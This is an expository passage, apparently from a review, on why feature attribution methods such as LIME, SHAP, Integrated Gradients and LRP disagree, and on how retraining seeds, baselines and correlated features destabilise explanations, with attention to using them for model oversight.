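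Which terms in the formula count as error depends on the question. Variation between seeds is noise if the question is which words matter for a kind of task. But when the goal is to oversee one deployed model, the differences between that model and versions retrained with other seeds are part of what is being measured. Averaging over them would give a stable result that doesn't describe the deployed model.

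Estimating the terms separately requires running every method on every seed's model. Hwang and colleagues changed the training seed while holding the explanation settings fixed, then did the reverse. This shows which source of variation is larger but not how the two interact. They also found that the seed they set for Kernel SHAP did not control all of its internal sampling, so part of the apparent effect of one setting may be sampling noise.

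A value of G applies only to the range of items in the study. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured how many brands language models named when repeatedly asked for product recommendations. With five runs per question, G was 0.96 across 250 different questions but 0.27 (interval 0.00 to 0.52) across five versions of the same question. Different questions produce very different brand counts, so they are easy to tell apart, like the two prompts in the pooling example. Żatuchin had earlier recommended fixed numbers of runs, but withdrew them after discovering that the figures came from synthetic data. Żatuchin now recommends running a pilot and setting the number of runs to four times the ratio of residual variance to item variance, which is the Spearman-Brown formula solved for a reliability of 0.8. For a single-run reliability of 0.4, this again gives six runs.

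Pilots with few methods or models may not be able to estimate G usefully. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of agent software, and scored more than 60,000 answers. G for a single combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which spans worthless to very good. More answers per benchmark would have helped little, because the uncertainty comes largely from having only six models and four benchmarks. A comparison of three attribution methods on two models provides even less information for estimating G, however many inputs it covers.

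## Comparing attribution methods on one model

The simplest comparison applies different attribution methods to the same model and input. The best-known example is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024), which gave the problem its name.

Krishna and colleagues began by interviewing 25 data scientists from three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees were recruited through the companies' explainability groups, so they probably used these methods more than most practitioners do, and the figures may not generalize.

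In the interviews, practitioners also explained what they count as a disagreement. They typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. Of the 25 interviewed, 21 cared about which features were on the list, 19 about whether each one counted for or against the prediction, and 18 about their order. Sixteen also compared particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. But 24 thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. So the six measures that Krishna and colleagues built from these answers use only the ranks and signs of the scores.

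| Measure | What it counts | Random result, top 5 of 7 | Random result, top 11 of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k in common (top-k overlap) | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and at the same rank | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same rank and sign | 0.07 | 0.01 |
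| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two columns show the average result for two methods that order the features at random and pick each sign by a coin flip. One column matches the study's setting for the COMPAS data, with seven features and k = 5. The other matches its setting for AG News, a collection of news sentences, with k = 11, or about a quarter of the words in an average sentence.

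### Results on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that uses weighted regression), the gradient and two variants of the gradient. The variants were Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The team used models ranging from logistic regression to an image network, and the datasets COMPAS, German Credit, AG News and ImageNet.

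On COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Scores for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than for the other measures. Random orderings also score highest on these two measures, so the difference doesn't show that the methods agree more on which features matter than on the features' exact ranks.

Krishna and colleagues treat feature agreement below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement. When comparing the top five of seven features, agreement of 0.75 gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.714) / (1 − 0.714) = 0.125, so two methods could pass while agreeing barely more than random lists would. On AG News, the same agreement gives a kappa of about 0.67, a much stricter test. Using one raw cut-off for both datasets therefore overstates agreement on the seven-feature dataset.

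Rank agreement on AG News was below 0.1 for most pairs. The measure gives no credit for a word that is one place out, so Krishna and colleagues overstate the problem when they interpret this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. If two methods list the same 11 words in the same order, except that the first word in one list is last in the other, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. The methods still disagreed on the other measures. LIME's rank correlation with the other five methods averaged 0.27, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.11. One of the better pairs, the gradient and Gradient × Input, had a feature agreement of 0.61, or a kappa of about 0.48.

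On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of only 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the image, whereas the two gradient-based methods scored individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this difference in feature size may explain the contrast. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the two pairs differ in method as well as feature size. One could test the explanation by adding up each gradient-based method's pixel scores within each region and comparing the totals.

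The sign of the scores may also have contributed. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is negative for any pixel below the baseline. SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by this difference. If the rankings kept the signs, two methods that identified the same pixels as important could still have a correlation near zero.

Sarpong and Commey later simplified these results, writing that the median rank correlation in the study was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues give no overall median. They use 0.5 as the cut-off below which they call a rank correlation a non-trivial disagreement. The correlations they report run from about 0 to 0.90, and a single median across tables, text and images would mean little.

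### How practitioners choose between conflicting attributions

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study, also with 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of attributions for a neural network trained on COMPAS. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two attributions mostly or completely disagreed. This is weak evidence of how often methods conflict, because the researchers picked the cases and describe their selection inconsistently. In the main text they write that they chose cases with high disagreement, but in an appendix they write that they chose the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods.

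When participants preferred one attribution, about a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the attribution matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, they preferred LIME or SHAP because the data were in a table. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7%.

Choosing between attributions by intuition is especially bad for oversight because a counterintuitive attribution can be evidence of a fault. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", and a reviewer who kept whichever attribution looked sensible would have discarded the one that showed this.

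Participants handled disagreements similarly in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way of resolving them, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's introduction reports that 86% of participants used rules of thumb or were unsure what to do, but this is 12 of those 14 people, not of all 25.

### Why methods disagree

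Some disagreement would remain even if every method worked perfectly. For the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the gradient is (2, 1), which ranks x₁ first. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (2, 5), which ranks x₂ first. If the baseline is instead the average input, and that average is (0, 5), Integrated Gradients gives (2, 0), which ranks x₁ first again. All three results are correct, as we can check from the formula. They differ because the gradient measures how fast the output would change if a feature changed, while Integrated Gradients measures how much of the change in output from the baseline a feature accounts for.

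This explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found in both logistic regression and neural networks. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Logistic regression only applies an S-shaped curve to a linear formula, which rescales every feature's gradient by the same factor, so the model's complexity can't have caused the split there.

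Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, used simulated data to study the effect of the baseline. They trained a network on 2,000 cases in which the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and X₂ averaged 2. With a baseline of zero, X₂ should get an average score of about 2. With the average input as the baseline, its score should average zero, although its effect on the outcome is the same. In a case where X₂ equals 2, it would show a large contribution with the zero baseline and none with the average baseline.

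Changing the baseline can even reverse an attribution's sign, and both signs can be correct. One interviewee in the study by Krishna and colleagues described two attributions for a refused loan, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it. The interviewee thought that only the first was compatible with trusting the model. But suppose a model adds to an applicant's risk for every missed payment, and the applicant has missed two. Those payments raise the risk compared with an applicant who has missed none, but lower it compared with an average of three. The charts would need to show which baseline was used.

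Koenen and Wright also repeated the COMPAS comparison and found that the methods disagreed about which features mattered most for a given defendant. When they instead compared each feature's scores across defendants, the methods agreed well, except for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Both results can occur in a linear model, where moving the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. This leaves the order of the defendants unchanged but can change the order of the features for each defendant. The methods may therefore be interchangeable for finding defendants for whom age mattered more than usual, but not for deciding whether age mattered more than prior convictions in one case.

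Attributions can depend on which of a language model's outputs is explained for a given word, such as its logit, probability or log-probability. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next word before converting all the scores into probabilities. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to all three outputs for the same generated words. Rank correlations between the resulting attributions of the prompt were 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. These are as low as many correlations between different methods, even though the method, model and words were the same.

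The logit differs from the other two because a prompt word can raise the logits of all possible next words equally. That word then gets credit for the logit but none for the probability, which hasn't changed. Probability and log-probability differ because Integrated Gradients follows a path. At any point, their gradients differ only by a common factor, so the plain gradient would rank the prompt words identically. But the factor changes along the path, and when Integrated Gradients explains the probability, it gives more weight to the stretch where the probability is high.

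Methods also treat missing features differently. Suppose a model computes f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both features average 0, and we want to explain the prediction for the input (1, 1). If we replace a missing feature with values drawn from the data regardless of the other feature, the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If we draw only values consistent with the other feature, x₁ can be inferred from x₂, so each gets 0.5. The second calculation gives half the credit to an input the model never uses. That could be acceptable for studying what information the prediction reflects, but if x₂ were a protected characteristic and we wanted to know whether the model uses it, the 0.5 would falsely indicate that it does.

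Changing the feature size or the random sample can change an attribution even when the method stays the same. Bansal (2020), in *SAM The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters*, shows 12 attributions for one image that a network classified as a match stick. They were made by varying one setting at a time in four methods, and all 12 differ. One of the methods slides a blank patch across the image and records the change in output. As the patch grows from 5 to 53 pixels wide, the region credited around the flame grows too. LIME gives a different attribution when rerun with a new random seed.

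A lack of samples can't explain much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found on COMPAS. They used 2,000 samples for LIME and KernelSHAP, and the dataset's seven features have only 128 possible subsets. They also increased the sample sizes until the attributions stopped changing noticeably.

More computation doesn't always make the scores converge, though. Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the change in the output, but the median error was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The main cause was that the model switched sub-networks along the path, which made the output jump in ways that gradients don't capture. With the choice of sub-networks held fixed, the error fell steadily, to 17% at 200 steps.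 The ranking was still useful even with switching, since it beat random orderings on 91% of the generated words in a test that removed high-scoring words.

### Telling a conflict from two different questions

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements to five choices, and each method makes at least one of them:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
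- which altered inputs count as nearby
- for methods that pass credit backwards through a network's layers, what quantity the layers must conserve

They argue that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually a mistake, because the answer depends on which of these choices you prefer.

An overseer can use the list to investigate a particular disagreement. They first record the choices behind each attribution, the output it explains and the size of the features. They then rerun each method several times, because a disagreement no larger than the variation between reruns is estimator noise. Finally, they recalculate the attributions using the same baseline, output and features wherever possible. In the linear example above, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out ablation produce identical scores when given the same baseline.

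If a gap remains, it helps to ask what each attribution predicts about a specific change to the input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ on min(x₁, x₂) even when every setting they share is matched, but neither is meant to predict the effect of removing one feature, so removing a feature could not prove either wrong. But if two methods are both meant to estimate how much the output drops when a certain passage is deleted, and they give 0.1 and 0.6, at most one can be right, and deleting the passage would show which is closer.

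To tell whether two charts of attribution scores conflict, readers need to know the baseline each chart uses and the output it explains. Published attributions often leave out at least one of these.

### The attribution contract for generated text

Explaining generated text requires more choices, because each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen proposes stating these choices in an "attribution contract" with five parts: the model score to explain, what stays fixed, the output of interest, the process that generated it, and which features can receive credit.

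In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier words can receive credit for "noir", Integrated Gradients gives most of it to "Le chien est", because these words help predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, most of the credit goes to "black". Another option is to explain the whole French sentence at once by adding up the log-probabilities of its words.

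Whether an attribution can give credit to the model's own words affects the ranking of the prompt words, not just their share of the credit. Nguyen compared attributions with and without this option on 120 questions. The two rankings of the prompt words had a correlation of 0.63, and their top fives shared 56% of their words on average. The answers were at most 16 tokens long and all of the attributions used Integrated Gradients, so the size of the effect could be quite different for longer answers or other methods.

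Long answers make attribution harder to use for oversight. Suppose a user's hint leads a model to write slanted reasoning, and the final answer follows from that reasoning. If we explain only the final answer and hold the reasoning fixed, the hint may get almost no credit, because the reasoning already contains the hint's effect. Explaining the reasoning and the answer together gives the hint credit for the words it helped produce. Someone checking whether the model admitted to using the hint could reach opposite conclusions from these two attributions, and would need the one that includes the reasoning.

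The contract restricts how to test an attribution, although it doesn't determine which question to ask. The test should alter only the features that can receive credit, keep everything the contract fixes unchanged, and measure the same score that the attribution explains. For instance, if the attribution explains a word's logit, the test should measure that logit rather than generate a new answer.

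### Preferences for certain words and positions

Different questions and settings may not explain all the disagreement on text. A method might also favour certain words or positions regardless of what the model does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this bias using data with nothing to learn. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to predict random labels for 20-token sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas. They repeated the training with ten seeds. As expected, the models performed at about chance level.

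For each test sequence, Kamp and colleagues recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest. The data contained no signal, so they expected the top score to fall equally often on each position and each kind of token. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first position. Integrated Gradients spread its top scores more evenly across positions but gave them to full stops more often than to commas.

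Such preferences could come from the model. Even a network trained on random labels may be most sensitive to the first token. Kamp and colleagues reply that if the model were the only source, all methods would show the same preference on the same trained copy, and they don't. This shows that the method matters, but it doesn't prove that the preference is an error. The gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different things, so a model could be most sensitive to the first token while full stops contribute most to its output.

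The method that differed most from the others also had the strongest preferences overall, which is better evidence of a fault. Kamp and colleagues found this both on the artificial data and on a real task, detecting statements of cause and effect in English. It suggests that an attribution that differs from the rest deserves extra suspicion. The majority can still be wrong, since several gradient-based methods can share a preference. The study also covered only six methods on two models, so the link could easily be weaker elsewhere.

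The newer model was not clearly better. Where one model had the stronger preference for positions, the other tended to have the stronger preference for certain tokens. An overseer therefore can't measure a method's biases on one model and use them to correct its results on another. But random-label data are easy to make, so anyone who plans to rely on a method could run this test on their own type of model. If the method keeps scoring the first token highest when the labels are random, a high score for the first word of a real prompt is weak evidence that the word mattered to the model.

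### Comparing phrases instead of words

Two attribution methods may pick different words but the same phrase, as when one picks "the" and the other picks "dog" in "the dog". *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, the 2024 study that merged adjacent high-scoring tokens, examined this on a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Kamp and colleagues report that the methods had different preferences for nouns, determiners and punctuation but often picked the same phrase.

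Grouping words into phrases raises agreement by chance, as grouping correlated columns does. Suppose a sentence has 24 words in six phrases of equal length. Two methods that each pick one word at random will choose the same word about 4% of the time and the same phrase about 17% of the time. If two methods choose the same phrase in half of all such sentences, their raw agreement is 0.5, but their kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.4. Grouping words never lowers raw agreement, so only kappa can show a real improvement.

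Comparing attributions by phrase is precise enough for finding which passage of a long document led to a claim, but it can miss disagreements about why a model refused a request. In "not safe for children", one method might credit "not" and another "children". These would suggest quite different reasons for the refusal, but a phrase-level comparison would count them as agreement.

### Does disagreement discredit the methods?

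The case against these methods starts with how people use them. Someone who runs LIME or Integrated Gradients usually wants to know which features mattered, and gets a chart that appears to show them. If six methods give six different charts and there is no principled way to pick one, a company that wants its model to look fair can keep trying methods until one gives race a low score. It could do the same within one method by changing the patch size or the baseline. Each chart may correctly answer some question, but that doesn't help the people affected if nobody had a good reason for choosing that question.

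Even closely related methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP can disagree. On AG News, KernelSHAP's correlation with five other methods, including LIME, averaged 0.11. Unless some of the other correlations were negative, its correlation with LIME was at most about 0.57. The two methods weight their damaged inputs differently, but few users would choose between them for that reason.

However, the earlier linear and three-feature examples show that disagreement alone isn't evidence of error. In both, correct calculations on fully visible functions put different features first. Koenen and Wright conclude that the disagreement on real data comes mainly from how the methods measure effects, not from differences in their quality. If they are right, methods that measure the same thing should agree. On COMPAS, the gradient did agree with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients.

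The evidence from text is less consistent. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient-based methods agreed with each other more than with LIME or KernelSHAP. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* found nearly the reverse. LIME and another version of SHAP agreed most, and every pair that included Integrated Gradients or Gradient × Input agreed least. If disagreement depended only on what the methods measure, the same families should agree in both studies. But the studies used different models, datasets and versions of SHAP, so the conflict between them does not conclusively refute that explanation. Differences in what the methods measure clearly explain much of the disagreement on small tabular models, but nobody has shown that they explain most of it on language models.

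Even if they did, the explanation would support much of the critics' case. An overseer who needs one label per feature has to choose which question the attribution method should answer, and that choice can determine whether a model passes, as with the model that names two passages containing the same answer. The overseer would have to decide whether relying on a passage means that the answer would have changed without it, and then use that definition explicitly when questioning the model.

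The best attribution method often depends on the decision the overseer has to make. To learn whether a user's hint changed an answer, the overseer should remove the hint and check whether the answer changes. Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide credit among several overlapping documents, provided the documents can sensibly be removed in any combination. The gradient suits questions about small changes, such as whether slightly different wording would change a borderline decision. The overseer should fix the method, baseline and output before looking at any scores, because when methods disagree, choosing afterwards makes it possible to pick a favourable result.

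An attribution method can give a wrong answer even when the question is well chosen. In Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model, Integrated Gradients had a typical error of 17% after 200 steps, even with the choice of sub-networks held fixed. Nguyen also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing on some tasks.

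## Retraining the model with a different random seed

Estimator noise is the variation between reruns of an attribution method on a fixed model. People often confuse it with the effect of retraining the model. Using more samples reduces estimator noise, but it can't remove real differences between retrained copies.

*The Attribution Impossibility* measured both effects on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which have 30 features and so 435 feature pairs. It used the flip rate, which is how often two sets of scores rank a pair in opposite orders. If the order is random, the flip rate is about 50%. A pair counts as unstable if its flip rate is above 10%.

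| What changed | Unstable pairs | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP rerun on one network, 50 background samples | 11% | 3% |
| KernelSHAP rerun on one network, 200 background samples | 4% | 2% |
| Network retrained, 20 copies | 87% | 28% |

KernelSHAP fills in missing features using rows of data called background samples. Using more of them removed over half of the instability on the fixed network, but retraining had a far larger effect. For example, the order of two features, the perimeter and area of a sample's largest cell nuclei, never flipped when KernelSHAP ran again on the same network, but it flipped 40% of the time between retrained copies. Rerunning KernelSHAP alone would not have revealed that the order was unstable.

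The 87% may be too high, because the paper's experiments generally changed the split between training and test data along with the seed. For tree-based models, keeping the data fixed lowered the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%. A new split changes both the training data and the test cases, so the test set may not explain the whole gap.

A seed also controls several sources of randomness, including the initial weights, the order of the training data and dropout, which switches off random units during training. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* varied these three separately and trained 100 networks for each. On three tabular datasets, networks with different initial weights generally shared the fewest top features, even when they predicted the same class. The three sources differed less on images. A stability test that only reshuffles the training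 data could therefore miss much of the variation.

### Text classifiers that differ only in their seed

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model, to distinguish opinion pieces from news reports. They trained every copy on the same 8,000 articles and changed only the seed. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and only the small output layer was initialized randomly, so they had less room to diverge than networks trained from scratch.

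The team then selected sets of copies whose accuracy on 1,000 test articles did not differ significantly. They explained the predictions for two news texts of about 50 tokens each, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, until each token has a share of it. It uses no random sampling, so estimator noise can't explain differences between copies.

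| Copies compared | Accuracy | Correlation, text 1 | Correlation, text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 most accurate | 95.4–96.6% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 50 closest in accuracy | 95.3–95.6% | 0.12 | 0.34 |

A correlation of 1 would mean all the copies had identical explanations, and 0 would mean the explanations were unrelated. Restricting the comparison to copies with almost the same accuracy didn't raise the correlation, so a few badly trained copies can't have caused the disagreement. The correlation depended much more on the choice of text, and two texts are too few to establish a typical value.

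For another news article, the copies with seeds 1 and 2 put most weight on punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. The copy with seed 3 put it on nouns such as "government" and "European Union". All three classified the article correctly. A reader would conclude from the first two that the classifier relies on sentence structure, and from the third that it relies on political vocabulary.

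Some of this variation may come from LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because its scores depend on how a network is implemented. Repeating the study with Integrated Gradients, which doesn't have this problem, would help show how much the copies really differ.

Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as its adjectives and verbs. Its explanations never varied, because its training always reaches the same solution, but its accuracy was only 88.9%. This stability also doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. Two of the 19 features, vocabulary variety and average word length, describe the whole article, so scores for individual words can't represent them.

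### What makes explanations more stable

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) extended this work in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* to see what affects stability. They again fine-tuned 200 copies for each dataset, kept those with equivalent accuracy, and explained texts that all the remaining copies classified the same way.

In the simplest task, the models had to tell ten-word sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James". The explanations gave the name nearly all the credit and were almost identical across copies. Shuffling the words in the sentences made the explanations slightly less stable.

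Stability fell further, to about 0.7, for a class whose sentences had a random word in place of the name. The models could recognise this class only by the absence of "John", and LRP can only score words that are present. This matters for oversight because many decisions depend on something being absent. If a filter passes a message because it contains no threats, there is no threatening word to score.

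The type of task had the largest effect. Explanations were more stable when models sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than when they sorted articles into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, which would fit the result for "John" and "James". But the abstracts were also shorter and in English, and the team used a different language model for them.

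The 0.7 can't be compared directly with the correlations in the table, because Loncour and colleagues correlate each copy's explanation with the average of all the others. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to any one copy, which raises the correlation. With 100 copies, the result is roughly the square root of the average correlation between two copies. A value of 0.7 therefore corresponds to about 0.5 between two copies, and the 0.15 for text 1 would become about 0.38 on their measure.

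*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* also found that stability depends on the task. It compared nine copies of wav2vec2, a speech model, fine-tuned with different seeds to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender or the command in a recording. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task. The study measured how much the 20% of input parts with the highest attribution scores overlapped between copies. The chance baseline, shuffled scores, should give an overlap of about 0.2.

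When the methods scored small slices of the recording, the median overlap was below 0.6 in almost every case. An overlap of 0.6 gives a kappa of 0.5. Integrated Gradients was usually the most consistent method, and its highest median was about 0.7, for identifying gender. LIME was often barely above the shuffled baseline, but this may have little to do with retraining. A three-second recording contains 300 slices of 10 milliseconds, and LIME has to estimate all their scores from random deletions. Without rerunning LIME on a single copy of the model, we can't tell how much of its disagreement comes from noise in those estimates.

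Agreement was much higher for recognising commands when LIME and ablation removed whole words. A command usually depends on one or two words, so the copies have little room to differ, whereas a person's voice runs through the whole recording and each copy can use a different part of it. Averaging fine-grained scores within each word did not bring the same improvement, so the gain seems to come from removing whole words, not just from reporting one score per word.

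### Equally accurate models that use different features

Retraining is one way to get models that perform equally well but work differently. Researchers call the existence of such models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of an event.

Spieker and colleagues studied the effect of retraining on models that identify which object in a street scene caused a car's action. They kept models that reached at least 95% of the best model's performance, which left all 100 tree-based models but only 32 of 116 graph neural networks. Kappas for the top features were 0.6 to 0.9, but the chance correction probably inflates them, as noted earlier. Kendall's W for the whole ranking was only 0.32 for the tree-based models and 0.07 for the graph neural networks.

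These values of W may be low partly because the models' feature scores describe different objects. Each model's scores were for the object it identified as responsible, which might be a pedestrian for one model and a parked van for another. Counting only models that identified the correct object removes this problem and raises W to 0.40 and 0.14. But kappa for the graph networks fell under the same restriction, which supports the suspicion that their W rose because fewer models remained in each scene, not because the models agreed more.

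The type of model can matter more than the seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared SHAP rankings on 24 tabular datasets, using only inputs for which five models predicted the same label. In additional tests with other linear models, rankings from linear models correlated at 0.76 to 0.83 with each other, but only at 0.39 to 0.47 with those from tree-based models. In a separate comparison, rankings from neural networks correlated at 0.55 with each other, hardly more than the 0.51 with those from linear or tree-based models.

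Some of the gap between linear and tree-based models may come from the attribution method. The main comparison used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and versions of SHAP can differ in how they fill in missing features. The models also differed slightly in accuracy, averaging 79% for logistic regression and 82% to 83% for the trees. Models that predict the same label can still give it different probabilities, which could change the scores.

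Thackshanaramana B also reports a correlation of 1.000 between copies of XGBoost, a tree-based model, trained with different seeds. This is weak evidence of stability because XGBoost doesn't sample the data at random by default, so changing the seed probably produced identical models. The breast cancer test with 23% unstable pairs also used XGBoost, but with each tree trained on a random 80% of the rows.

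The type of model can affect an audit. On census data about income, XGBoost and logistic regression made the same predictions for 200 people, but for 99.5% of them the top three features differed. XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might flag only the logistic regression. But the relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost could be getting information about sex from that column.

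### The theorem about correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that a ranking of correlated features can't have three desirable properties at once. Write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f. The properties are:

- **Faithful:** if φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f), the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

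The theorem assumes that for two correlated features j and k, some model f gives j the higher score and another model f′ gives k the higher score. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts either j above k or k above j. Assume it puts j above k. The other case works the same way, with f in place of f′.
2. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for f′.
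3. But f′ gives k the higher score, so a faithful ranking must put k above j.
4. A ranking can't put each feature above the other, so no ranking has all three properties.

This argument works for any attribution method, and for scores on one output as well as averages over a dataset. It requires that f and f′ both exist and that training can produce them. Both exist if features j and k are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping the two inputs of a model that relies more on j then gives an equally accurate model that relies more on k. If the training procedure also treats the columns alike, it is equally likely to produce either model, so any fixed ranking of j and k is wrong for half the copies.

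Correlated features tend to swap order when the model is retrained if their importance is also similar. In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flips 48% of the time in tree-based models. Average area and average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flips only 2% of the time because their importance clearly differs.

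Correlation between two features can also make their scores differ greatly. Gradient boosting builds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. When two features are correlated, the one the first tree uses captures most of their shared signal, leaving less for the other. In an idealised model, the first feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times when ρ is 0.9. In experiments, the trees used the favoured feature about 2.0 times as often as the other when each tree had one split, and 1.3 times as often when trees were three levels deep. Random forests build their trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

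The paper's definitions need a small repair. They currently require a ranking faithful to f to put j above k, and a ranking faithful to f′ to put k above j. A stable ranking would have to do both, which is impossible even if the ranking doesn't have to be complete. Giving up completeness only helps if "faithful" means never reversing a model's order, which allows ties. A ranking that ties j and k is then faithful and stable but incomplete.

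Much of a ranking can still stay the same after retraining. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9 within groups of features, features from the same group changed order in 48% of comparisons between copies of the model, while features from different groups did so in fewer than 2%. About a third of 77 public tabular datasets showed no instability, but the survey had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting pairs that changed order at rates near its 10% threshold. A more detailed test on six datasets found 228 pairs of features whose average gap in importance was at least 1.96 times the gap's standard deviation across copies, and these pairs almost never changed order.

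### Averaging over retrained models

The paper's remedy, DASH, trains M copies of the model and averages each feature's importance across them. Variation specific to one copy tends to cancel out, and the variance of the average is 1/M that of a single copy. In a synthetic test, averaging 25 copies reduced the flip rate within groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model made no difference, because the variation came from training.

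Averaging doesn't automatically produce ties. Two nearly interchangeable features will still have slightly different averages, so the user needs a rule for when to call them tied. If Δ is the average gap between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across copies, then putting them in the right order 95% of the time requires

M ≥ 2.71 σ² / Δ²

For the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so this takes about 120 copies. The paper reports that the flip rate fell to zero with 50, but this is probably because the experiment had only 50 models, so every group of 50 distinct models was the same group and the order could not flip. By the formula that gives 120, averaging 50 new copies would still give the wrong order about 14% of the time.

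The paper also tests whether a pair has a reliable order by dividing the average gap, Δ, by its standard error, σ/√M. It calls the pair unstable if the result is below 1.96. But a higher result shows only which feature matters more on average. With 25 copies, a pair can pass when Δ is just 0.39σ. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about 35% of individual copies would then reverse the order. Counting how many of the 25 copies reverse the order is a better way to predict whether the next one will.

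Training 25 small tree-based models takes minutes, but training a large language model 25 times is rarely affordable. An alternative that takes less compute is to report one total for each group of correlated features. If one copy gives x₁ all the credit and another gives it to x₂, the two features have the same total in both copies. However, the overseer no longer knows which of the two features the deployed model uses.

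### When a seed difference is an error

Suppose a bank's credit model refuses an applicant, and the attribution says the main reason was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. A copy retrained with a different random seed would also have refused, but mainly because of income. Both attributions can be correct, but the bank used the first model, so only the first attribution can explain its decision. Averaging the two would give a more stable answer, but it might describe neither model. To check the first attribution, the bank should change the debt ratio and rerun the deployed model rather than compare the attribution with the copy's.

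*The Attribution Impossibility* raises the concern, in the context of American lending law, that the reason a lender gives for refusing an applicant could change with the training seed. This may seem unfair, and the arbitrariness comes from the bank's choice of model. An accurate attribution reveals the consequences of that choice. If lowering the debt ratio would change this model's decision and raising income would not, the applicant needs to know that. The bank should also disclose that it would have given a different reason if it had used another, equally accurate model.

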